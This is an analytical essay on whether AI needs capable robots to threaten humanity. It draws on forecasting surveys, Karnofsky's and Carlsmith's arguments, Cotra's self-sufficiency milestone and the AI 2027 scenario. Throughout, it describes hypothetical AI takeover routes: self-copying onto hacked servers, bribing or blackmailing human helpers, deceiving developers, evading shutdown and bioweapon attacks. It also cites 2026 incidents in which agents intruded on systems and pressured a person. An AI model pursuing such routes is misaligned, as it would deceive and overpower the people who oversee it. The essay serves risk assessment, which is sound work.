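Several skeptics named the difficulty of killing everyone as one of their best arguments. Flint pointed out that people are resilient and live in many different places and conditions. Flint thought an AI could wipe them all out only if it were relentlessly determined to, or so mindless that it destroyed virtually everything for raw material.

Judging by the study's numbers, this difficulty seems to account for a good part of the skeptics' low estimates. Their median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, about eight times their final median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's medians were 32% and 20%. If each pair of medians were one person's beliefs, the skeptic would expect humanity to escape extinction or permanent collapse in at least 88% of the cases in which AI killed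 that many people, while the concerned person could expect this in as few as 38%. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that skeptics may have been thinking of the difficulty of reaching people in remote areas, or of society's response to an extreme catastrophe. Robots would clearly help AI reach remote areas, but it is less clear that they would determine how well society responds.

Lee argues that a rogue AI would struggle to build an army because it would start without manpower, infrastructure or natural resources. In an exchange with readers, he considered what it could do with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers. In most developed countries it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would realize what they were building, and some would tell the government. A remote Pacific island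 would need ports and airports before factory construction could begin, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops might produce plenty of small arms but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

Lee's argument is fairly convincing about secret robot armies. But Butterick, in *Domination*, asks why an AI would build mechanical soldiers when simpler and cheaper methods exist, and calls the assumption that it would the "Skynet fallacy", after the AI in the *Terminator* films. Lee also assumes that the AI has to build its army from nothing. If companies have already sold millions of robots and governments have already bought fleets of armed drones, an AI would only need to take control of them. Lee accepts something close to this. He told a reader that people would plausibly be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so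 they should keep it away from weapons and other key infrastructure. His reassurance therefore depends partly on people showing that restraint, and he admitted that they may lack the foresight and discipline to do so.

### Slow learning and slow deployment

Moravec's paradox is one reason to expect physical skill to trail intellectual skill, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect the lag to last. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, which Lee discusses in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, they argue that most human knowledge is tacit, so nobody can simply write it down for a machine. They think that beyond a certain point, AI will improve only through long periods of interaction with the real world.

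Self-driving cars are one of their examples. By the late 2010s many companies had prototypes with basic driving abilities, but the cars had to handle many unusual situations that developers could discover only by trial and error on public streets. Waymo took more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service, in Phoenix, and its cars still relied on occasional help from remote operators when Lee wrote.

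Lee applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do their own engineering. In a discussion with readers of Understanding AI, he imagined a million of them, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, designing a rocket. They would finish the design much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test the rocket, and AI could speed up those steps only so much. One reader replied that engineers build new kinds of skyscraper without first watching prototypes collapse, because they can rely on simulations and past data, and that an AI could run many tests at once. Lee agreed that better simulations would replace some tests, but said others would still be needed because, for instance, a supplier might give the wrong specifications for a part. He is probably right that testing would prevent even a brilliant AI from perfecting robots in a week. But the skeptics' forecasts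 run to 2100, and it is hard to see why testing should take that long.

Deployment might take longer. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, separates invention, innovation and diffusion, and stresses the gap between AI models and useful products. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, creating a new language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and existing institutions to be enough to keep people in control.

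Their argument is broader than the claim about robots. In a diagram that Kalish discusses in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they reject the assumption that a more capable AI automatically becomes more powerful. An AI needs access, permission and equipment to affect the world, and people can withhold all three. The argument seems especially strong for robots, since a company can copy a program in seconds but has to manufacture, ship and maintain every machine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, recalls predictions from 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. When he wrote, the cars had reached about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities.

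Critics doubt that this pace will last. Kalish expects the profit motive and the race between the US and China to push AI past many obstacles. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Average adoption rates can also be misleading as a measure of risk, because slow adoption by law firms would not make anyone safer if armies, power companies and chip manufacturers had adopted AI decades earlier. For AI to do without people, machines would have to take over the jobs that sustain it. Those jobs are a small part of the economy, and the companies that do them may be among the quickest to automate.

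### Why the skeptics said 2450

The skeptics in the FRI study expected AI to become extremely capable. Their median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The two groups differed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. FRI asked by what year, if ever, participants would expect to agree that this had happened. To count, AI's power over people would have to at least match the power people held over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

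The wording explains some of this gap, because an AI could think better than people without having the power over them that people have over chimpanzees. Some skeptics also thought that AI would need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, and Ash pointed out that technology takes time and iteration to develop and deploy. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammal species that died out after humans arrived. James, a skeptic, would have judged the risk very differently for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. James thought it would take a long time to build AI that surpassed people, more time for it to become misaligned, and another long time before it tried to kill everyone.

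It is unclear how much of the gap between the skeptics' dates for powerful AI and for displacement is due to robots. The Forecasting Research Institute has only a preliminary explanation for the gap and lists it as a question for further research. There is some evidence that the overall pace of AI development mattered to the skeptics. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would be 0.05%, about half its level at the start of the study.

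An even chance that AI displaces humans by 2450 does not by itself make the risk before 2100 tiny. If the annual chance of displacement were constant from 2023, the chance by 2100 would be about 12%, a hundred times the skeptics' median estimate of 0.12% for existential catastrophe. A skeptic might reasonably think displacement much less likely in this century than in later ones, and so put the chance by 2100 well below 12%. But an estimate as low as 0.12% probably requires other reasons too, such as confidence that people will control AI or that AI will not want to harm them.

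Many of the skeptics' worries were about later centuries. FRI asked about several bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population through misaligned AI, and very low human well-being. The skeptics' median probability that at least one would happen was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%, but they spread it more evenly over the millennium, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100. Evidence that robots were arriving early should alarm such a skeptic, because it would be a reason to expect some of the later danger this century instead.

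### Where the argument is weakest

AI's dependence on people protects them only from an AI that plans to survive and judges its own situation correctly. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus doesn't care whether the AI keeps running afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can already make pandemic-causing viruses in the lab, and they want governments to secure laboratories and regulate the components. A system that pursued a goal without regard for its own upkeep would have no reason to spare the people who maintain it, and Flint's mindless AI might be like this. An AI that did want to survive might wrongly believe that it could manage without people, and fail only after the harm was done.

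How much this matters depends on how someone divides up the risk. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts existential catastrophe at 20% and attributes three-quarters of that to AI systems that would wait until they could survive without people. If the forecaster became certain that robots would stay inadequate until 2100, those 15 percentage points would disappear. The remaining five would still be more than forty times the median skeptic's whole estimate. To reach the skeptics' figure, the forecaster would also have to believe that accidents, misuse and reckless systems almost certainly won't kill everyone.

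Military robots complicate the argument. Lee thinks one of the most plausible existential risks from AI is that armies will build increasingly automated drones or other killer robots whose control systems go rogue or get hacked. This scenario requires robots, but they would not need the dexterity to repair a power line. The drones might eventually run out of fuel and spare parts, but by then they could have killed the people they attacked. Robots' clumsy hands are therefore better evidence that machines can't yet replace people than that they can't kill them.

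An AI that depended on people for physical work could also keep them alive without leaving them in charge. It might pay, deceive or threaten them to keep them working. Under FRI's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe only if humanity also died out or collapsed, though it might be one under Toby Ord's broader definition. The dependence argument is therefore a better reason to expect humanity to survive than to expect people to stay in control.

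Inadequate robots can keep the risk low until 2100 only if they stay inadequate for the rest of the century, however clumsy they still are in 2030. Suppose machines able to replace people in AI's supply chains have just a 20% chance of arriving in each decade after 2030, if they haven't already. The chance that none arrive by 2100 is then 0.8^7, or about 21%. To put the chance of arrival by 2100 below 10%, someone would have to put the chance in each decade below about 1.5%.

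That is hard to combine with a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. AI that surpassed people at nearly all economically important thinking would presumably be better at designing robots and planning the factories to build them. The skeptic can cite Lee's point about tests or the long tail of tasks, or expect powerful AI to arrive late in the century. These are good reasons to expect a delay between powerful AI and capable robots, but much weaker reasons to expect a delay of several generations.

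If people are safe because AI needs them, they might choose to preserve that need. One of Lee's readers proposed considering a ban on robots dexterous enough to do the physical work that only people can do now. Another preferred to let each on-site operator control up to ten repair robots, with no connection to the internet. The first reader replied that inspectors could check a robot's dexterity more easily than whether it had a wireless connection, though a ban would have a huge economic cost. A third reader thought that aligning AI with human wishes would be cheaper in the long run than keeping it out of the physical world. A skeptic who expects neither such restrictions nor an end to progress in robotics has less reason to rely on AI's dependence on people.

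### What would count as evidence

Someone who thinks the risk is low because AI needs people should watch how much of the work that sustains AI still depends on them. A single demonstration is weak evidence of this, because it doesn't show how long the robot could work before it needed repair. It would be far more informative if robots ran part of a supply chain, such as a mine, a chip factory or a power network, for months without human help, including through breakdowns and bad weather. The ability to repair other robots should count heavily, because a fleet that needs human mechanics still depends on people.

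The best records would show how often robots needed human help, and with which tasks. Waymo's cars carried passengers without a driver while remote operators still occasionally helped them, so counting driverless trips alone would have hidden some of the cars' dependence on people. If robots spread to thousands of sites and the same few repairs still needed people year after year, that would support the skeptics' belief in a long tail of tasks that robots can't do, and they could lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. They should raise those estimates if robots learned to do the remaining repairs one after another.

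The share of jobs that robots can do is a poor measure of how much AI depends on people. In the example of 1,000 jobs, AI would still need people after robots had learned 990 of them. A better measure is how long the power stations, data centers and factories behind AI could keep running if everyone who works in them went home. If that time grew from days to years, it would undermine the main reason for thinking AI has to keep people alive, even if no robot had yet built the model car.

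## The view that AI could cause catastrophe without robots

An AI without robots might still do enormous harm if it got enough people to cooperate, because people already have hands, vehicles, laboratories and weapons. It could hire someone to repair a power line, for example. Rosenberg and colleagues report that Quentin, a concerned participant in the FRI study, thought people might carry out an AI's plans willingly, or because it bribed or blackmailed them. Quentin also thought that many of the necessary actions could take place entirely in computer systems, and that governments might misuse AI and then lose control of it.

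These routes differ in who wants the harm. When people misuse AI, they want the harm and the AI supplies the skill. When an AI recruits helpers, it has the aim and they supply the hands. FRI asked participants about these possibilities separately, and the median answers for human extinction by 2100 were very different:

| Cause of extinction | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately using AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |
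| AI acting intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI acting unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |

Misuse seems to account for about a thirtieth of the concerned group's estimate of extinction risk and half of the skeptics', though medians don't strictly add up. Evidence that AI helps people build weapons therefore bears on a larger share of the skeptics' worry. The concerned group should care more about whether an AI could find helpers and computers for its own purposes.

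### An attack over the internet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, makes this argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems would work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The AI in his main example is no smarter than a person and has no body, but it can do anything someone working remotely from a computer can do.

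What makes it dangerous is the number of copies. Karnofsky supposes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing effort that went into training would then run the AI for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. The developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. (If each copy cost ten times as much to run, there would be about 30 million.) The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky thinks we should be worried if a huge population of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilization using only the internet, and so we should worry about bodiless AIs too.

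Timothy B. Lee's doubts about secret robot armies apply here too, since officials and factory staff might notice what the AIs were doing. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs would try to avoid this by having human allies rent servers and buy property in their own names. They might recruit these allies through deception, threats or sincere promises to treat them well later. The AIs might also fool the company that runs them into thinking its servers were doing profitable work. Karnofsky admits that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't find it very comforting.

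Limiting AI to a few copies might not prevent a catastrophe either. A single AI that found security holes in other people's servers could copy itself onto them, recruit a few allies and earn money for more computers. To outsiders, this might look like people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

Robots do appear in Karnofsky's story. AIs with a safe base could build factories and military equipment, or get people to manufacture robots that the AIs could secretly control. He also thinks companies and armies may by then have put AI in charge of many robots and weapons. Someone could accept his account of how AIs would find a base and still think they would be stuck there until robots improved. He suggests other ways the AIs could win, such as controlling most other people's computer systems or using extremely powerful weapons, but these would require much more than a large population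 of remote workers.

### Does power require a body?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on AI that makes plans, understands its situation and has advanced capabilities. He counts an AI's capabilities as advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

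Carlsmith doesn't include manual work in this list, though research and engineering normally involve a good deal of it. To count as excelling at those tasks, an AI would have to automate them almost completely, and it could hardly automate laboratory science without some way to handle equipment. But it only has to excel at some of the tasks on the list, and it could hack, persuade and plan from a data center. Carlsmith would prefer a stricter threshold, at which machines could do roughly any job better and more cheaply than people, presumably including manual jobs such as plumbing. He doesn't think the threat depends on AI getting that far.

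He worries about AI that actively seeks power, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or outwit the people containing it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the last steps of his argument: some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered, and this will be an existential catastrophe. None of these steps mentions robots. A skeptic about bodiless AI should object to the second step, because AI would need some means of disempowering humanity.

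One common answer is that people came to control the fate of chimpanzees by being more intelligent, even though chimpanzees are stronger. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He also thinks a lone, uneducated human would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power came from groups of people who accumulated knowledge and tools and had hands to use those tools. An AI without a body would inherit the knowledge, but it would need people or machines to use most of the tools.

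Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more confident than Carlsmith. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligent AI could get people to do physical tasks for it. They also argue that we can predict that it would win without knowing its exact plan, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. This is a good reply to someone who demands a detailed story, but it is less convincing as a reply to Lee, because even the best chess program cannot win with only a king. Lee questions whether an AI would have enough resources to win, which depends largely on how easily it could persuade people to help it.

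### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

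AI shifted opinions 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public, and 5.6 points further than the top performers in a persuasion tournament. It beat elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions to study the AI that had beaten them, but it still won by 4.1 points. No individual debater or member of the public did better than the AI's average. In a later experiment, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

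The AI seems to have won by supplying more information faster. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. This is somewhat reassuring about spoken conversation, where an AI couldn't deliver 300 words in a second, though it could still talk to many people at once.

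In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence, so AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

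Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on a new decision about giving.

This fading matters less if an AI needs someone to send money or reveal a password once, because a few minutes of agreement would be enough. It matters more if the AI needs a helper to guard a secret server for a year, because it would have to keep persuading, paying or threatening that person. The experiments were also very different from recruiting accomplices. The participants had signed up for paid studies, and the most anyone asked of them was to donate up to a pound to a well-known charity.

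### Helpers who refuse or talk

Dean, a skeptic in the FRI study, expected that people would catch any AI short of superintelligence that tried to deceive them. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt this. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and false claims were correlated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. But someone chatting about policy has little reason to check what they are told, while a bank or a police force investigating a suspicious customer has much more time and better records.

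An AI can approach far more people than any human recruiter, but each person it approaches might report it. Suppose that each stranger has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 1% chance of reporting the AI, and otherwise ignores it. A helper and a report are equally likely to come first, so the chance of gaining five helpers before the first report is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and approaching more people doesn't raise it. If people were ten times as likely to help as to report, the chance would be (10/11)⁵, or about 62%.

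An AI might therefore gain more from seeming ordinary than from being eloquent. Few people would report an offer of normal work at a normal wage, and someone doing one small part of a plan might never learn the plan's purpose. How well this would work depends on the plan. Renting servers looks like ordinary business and much hacking needs no helpers, but building an army would be much harder to disguise.

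Payments and rented computers leave records, and institutions can control what an AI has access to. Carlsmith compares the AI to a contractor who cares only about his own income. His employer pays him but doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and the law discourages him from stealing. These safeguards work much less well if he is brilliant at hacking or avoiding detection, so they have to improve as the AI does.

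Carlsmith notes that people could use other AI systems to help with this. Stella, a concerned participant who was asked for the skeptics' best arguments, suggested that even a superintelligent AI might fail to hack military computers if many nearly equal systems had an interest in stopping it. Karnofsky replies to such arguments that a balance of power between AIs protects nobody if they all cooperate against people. Whether AIs would cooperate in this way is one of the main cruxes here. An AI looking for human helpers would have a hard time if other AIs reported it, but if they covered for one another, the number of copies would be a strength, as Karnofsky supposes.

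In the summer of 2026, AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision, got into real computer systems and in one case put pressure on a real person. These incidents are some direct evidence that an AI without a body can affect more than the server it runs on. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could keep what it had gained, because an intruder has to survive the owners' attempts to remove it.

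### The laboratory as a bottleneck

Some plans would need manual work that an AI can't do and that may be too skilled for an untrained helper. Biology is the most worrying case. Carlsmith observes that a system skilled in science could design a novel virus, but somebody would have to make the virus before it could do any harm.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with practical work in a biology laboratory. AI help made no clear difference on the trial's main measure. This suggests that a lack of physical skill can hold novices back even when they have good advice. An AI can explain how to handle a delicate sample, but the novice still has to do it, and may not notice or be able to describe what went wrong. However, a trial can easily miss a modest benefit, and later models may give more useful help.

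The trial also provides little evidence about helpers who are already trained. An AI that hired an experienced biologist wouldn't have to teach them to use a pipette. But the biologist would be more likely than a novice to recognize a dangerous request, and would probably have more to lose by agreeing to it.

Automated laboratories, where software controls machines that measure, mix and store samples, could ease the bottleneck. Some accept instructions from customers over the internet. The machines are robots of a sort, but they repeat a limited range of movements in a space arranged to suit them, so they need far less dexterity than a robot that could build a model car by following the instructions.

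Automating half of a procedure can help much less than automating all of it. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a novice gets each right 90% of the time. The whole procedure then succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If machines took over half of the steps and got each right 99% of the time, the success rate would rise only to about 32%, because the novice would still do the other ten. Full automation at the same reliability would raise it to about 82%.

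Even then, laboratory staff would load and fix the machines and deal with samples that didn't behave as expected. The owners could also check who their customers were and what they were ordering. With automation, an AI or a malicious person would depend less on one helper to do the physical work and more on a company failing to notice what they were doing. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how carefully the company screens customers and orders, so progress in laboratory automation should worry people less if screening improves with it.

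### Great harm and extinction

The most serious objection is that none of these routes would obviously kill everyone. An AI that crashed power grids or started a war could cause the worst disaster in history and still leave hundreds of millions of people alive. Some of the concerned participants saw merit in this objection. Asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Pascal wrote that killing everyone with current technology seemed extremely unlikely, at about 0.1%.

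Riley, another concerned participant, thought that an AI willing to kill 60% of people would probably not spare the rest. It might want their energy and materials, or want to be rid of survivors who resisted, or kill them as a side effect of enormous construction projects. These may be good reasons for the AI to go on, but they don't explain how it would. Construction on that scale needs a great many hands, and by then the AI would have killed most of the people whose hands it had been using. Riley's argument therefore brings robots back in, unless enough survivors kept working for the AI or it had already prepared a way to manage without them. (How an AI might survive after removing people is the subject of the next section.)

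The view is much stronger if catastrophe includes permanent loss of control. An AI that governed through frightened or well-paid people might never need robots, and Carlsmith is concerned with this kind of disempowerment. The FRI study counted such disempowerment only if humanity also died out or collapsed. One of the concerned participants lowered their estimate during the project, partly because they had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of either outcome.

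### What to watch instead of robots

On this view, the most important abilities are those an AI could use through a network or through other people. They include breaking into well-defended computer systems and keeping access to them, as well as the ability of an AI to pay for its own computers, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Persuasion matters most when it leads people to take risks for an AI over a long period, which is much harder than changing an opinion. In biology, the most informative tests would measure whether AI helps people complete practical laboratory work, since an AI that answers written questions well may not be much help in a laboratory.

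One FRI question, about whether developers would disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, comes close to combining these. Rosenberg and colleagues' examples of seeking power include taking control of a bank account, manipulating people into acting on the system's behalf, breaking into the controls of infrastructure and spreading copies of itself. An AI could do all of this from a data center. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe would be 30% if developers disabled a system after such behavior, compared with about 18% if that didn't happen.

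The concerned group's other answers only partly fit this view. They learned more from the question about AI replicating and avoiding shutdown than from the model car, but less from the questions about cyberattacks, lethal technology and AI influencing an election. They may still have thought hacking and persuasion important. They gave AI only a 2% chance of changing or heavily influencing an election by itself by 2030, and an event that unlikely adds little to the average. The question about lethal technology asked what superforecasters would believe, which is a poor test of what AI can do.

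A failure in robotics should reassure someone with this view only slightly. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks only two of those percentage points depend on capable robots. If robots still couldn't build a model car in 2030, and this halved that part of the risk, the estimate would fall to 19%. The forecaster might lower it further by treating the failure as a sign that AI in general had slowed down, as some of the concerned group probably did. But by then there should be direct tests of whether AI can hack, deceive and keep itself running, and the robotics result would add little to that evidence. Repeated failures in those tests, by systems performing at their full ability, would be a much better reason to lower the estimate.

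## The view that robots decide when AI could do without people

On a middle view of robotics, AI is likely to become dangerous before robots work well, and robots then determine when AI can stop cooperating with people and how fast its physical power grows. For example, AI might take control of a government or an army while it still relied on people to repair its power lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes forecasts and scenarios, seems to hold a view of this kind. In a write-up of an interview with him, Rodriguez notes that superintelligent AI, meaning AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task, will at some point be limited by its inability to affect the physical world directly.

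On this view, it matters how much time passes between AI being able to take control and AI being able to survive without people. If AI could take control by 2035 but robots couldn't replace people until 2045, a hostile AI would need people for ten years. If hundreds of millions of adequate robots were already at work when AI became able to take control, it might hardly need people at all.

### Self-sufficient AI

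In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than AGI. She would call an AI population self-sufficient if, with its chips, factories and robots, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

That requires growth as well as upkeep. The AI population could run some extra copies by writing more efficient software, but after that it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new sources of power. Over longer periods it would need substitutes for raw materials that ran short, and protection from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

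The definition covers what AI has taken over as well as what it can do. If AI could run every power station but people still ran most of them, the AI population would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between ability and adoption to be short, because AI companies, chip factories and the firms that equip them would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

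Cotra chose the milestone partly because an AI that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy itself too. The real threshold may be a little lower than her definition implies, because an AI with five years of spare chips and parts would only need robots good enough to work out how to do the missing jobs in that time. She also thinks AI could plausibly take over the world, and keep control of it, while people still did some key physical tasks.

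### From earpieces to robot factories

AI could run an economy by directing human workers well before it can do without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do, so they would need little expertise of their own. Lee, the journalist who doubts that AI could raise a secret robot army, expects this to be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

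Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, but suggests that an AI population with millions of robots might need only thousands, for the odd jobs that remained. Lee thinks it would still need far more than that, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are scattered. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be there to do the other 1%, and the same goes for crawl spaces, forests and telephone poles all over the world.

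The number of human workers an AI needs determines how much cooperation it has to obtain. Tens of millions of workers could stop it by staying at home, but if it needed only a few hundred, it might be able to bribe, threaten or win over enough of them. On this view, the danger could rise a good deal before robots take over every job.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the growth of an AI-run economy into three phases: first AI directs human labor, then machines and factories reproduce themselves, and finally factories build products with atomic precision. Hadshar and Davidson's *The Industrial Explosion* also considers AI-directed labor, but David Manheim objected that it underestimates how productive such labor could be. In his view, it assumes that worker quality follows a bell curve, when the best workers may be many times better than the average.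 Differences that large seem more plausible for finding a fault in a machine than for carrying bricks.

AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent AI directing people and robots in biology laboratories until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find such a method but thinks it could take decades. To the extent that Cotra is right, clumsy humanoids are a less reliable sign that AI will keep needing people.

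### When AI might become self-sufficient

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, in which case better AI could quickly put existing designs to work. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades. A robot wouldn't be worth buying if it had to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor had worn out. Even after someone builds a prototype with every ability it needs, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20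 years to get 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots into use. He once wrote that a company's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots weren't everywhere, and he couldn't say exactly why.

The other big disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work by then because automating it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

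The profit motive is strong in chip factories, which can't keep up with demand. The moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is weaker among their thousands of suppliers. Cotra relies on general-purpose robots there, so her forecast depends heavily on robots learning unfamiliar jobs without much special training. If each obscure job needs its own data and engineers, dates closer to Lee's seem right.

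### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that puts these stages in order. In the worse of its two endings, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that some of the developer's researchers believe is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers didn't intend. In that ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their own future. The AI has gained its influence by then through good advice, office politics and ordinary lobbying.

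The scenario's robots come afterwards, from special economic zones that the US and China set up in 2028, where AI does the planning and the governments waive most of the rules. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high salaries to build factories, and the AI directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month and use most of their new manufacturing capacity to build more capacity. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

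In this story, the AI gains control without robots, and weapons do most of the killing. Robots kill the people the weapons missed and keep everything running afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

The group has since revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. An update from the AI Futures Project (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions affect the dates for robots only indirectly, by changing when software could design the robots and manage their factories.

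The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and governments negotiate severe limits on robot production. Even with these limits, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months.

### How fast robots could multiply

If a fleet of robots doubles every T years, the time it takes to grow from N₀ robots to N is

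t = T × log₂(N/N₀)

One million robots would have to double about ten times to pass one billion, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That would take about five years if they doubled every six months, ten if they doubled every year, and 20 if they doubled every two years. Starting with ten million robots would save only a little over three doublings. The early years would look unimpressive, since a fleet that started at one million and doubled every year would have 32 million robots after five years, about 3% of one billion.

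Breakdowns greatly slow the growth of a robot fleet. Suppose a million robots build another million in a year, but half of the original million wear out. The fleet grows by 50% instead of doubling, and at that rate it needs about 17 years to reach a billion.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of how quickly machines could reproduce. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and chips do all the work, so the economy can manufacture its own workers along with everything else. He then uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. He finds that with 2017 American production methods and no new technology, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for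 the time it takes to build things.

Today's growth is so much slower because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building extra factories would also achieve little when nobody is available to work in them. In Binder's calculation, robots and chips make up such a small part of total output that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the result.

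*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports measured growth rates, which reflect what customers bought from factories staffed by people.

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumption or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Annual production of humanoids, 2022–2025 | 6 months | Tiny starting numbers, mostly research and marketing demand |
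| Denain and Rivière | Annual production of four-legged robots | 10 months | More reliable trend |
| Denain and Rivière | Annual production of robot arms | About 8 years | Mature market |
| Binder | Output of an automated economy | About 1 year | Reinvests nearly everything, no new technology |
| Binder | The same economy, consuming half its output | 20 months | Half goes to people's needs |
| AI Futures Project | Robot economy of the special zones | About 1 year, less with trade | Superintelligence designs and manages it |

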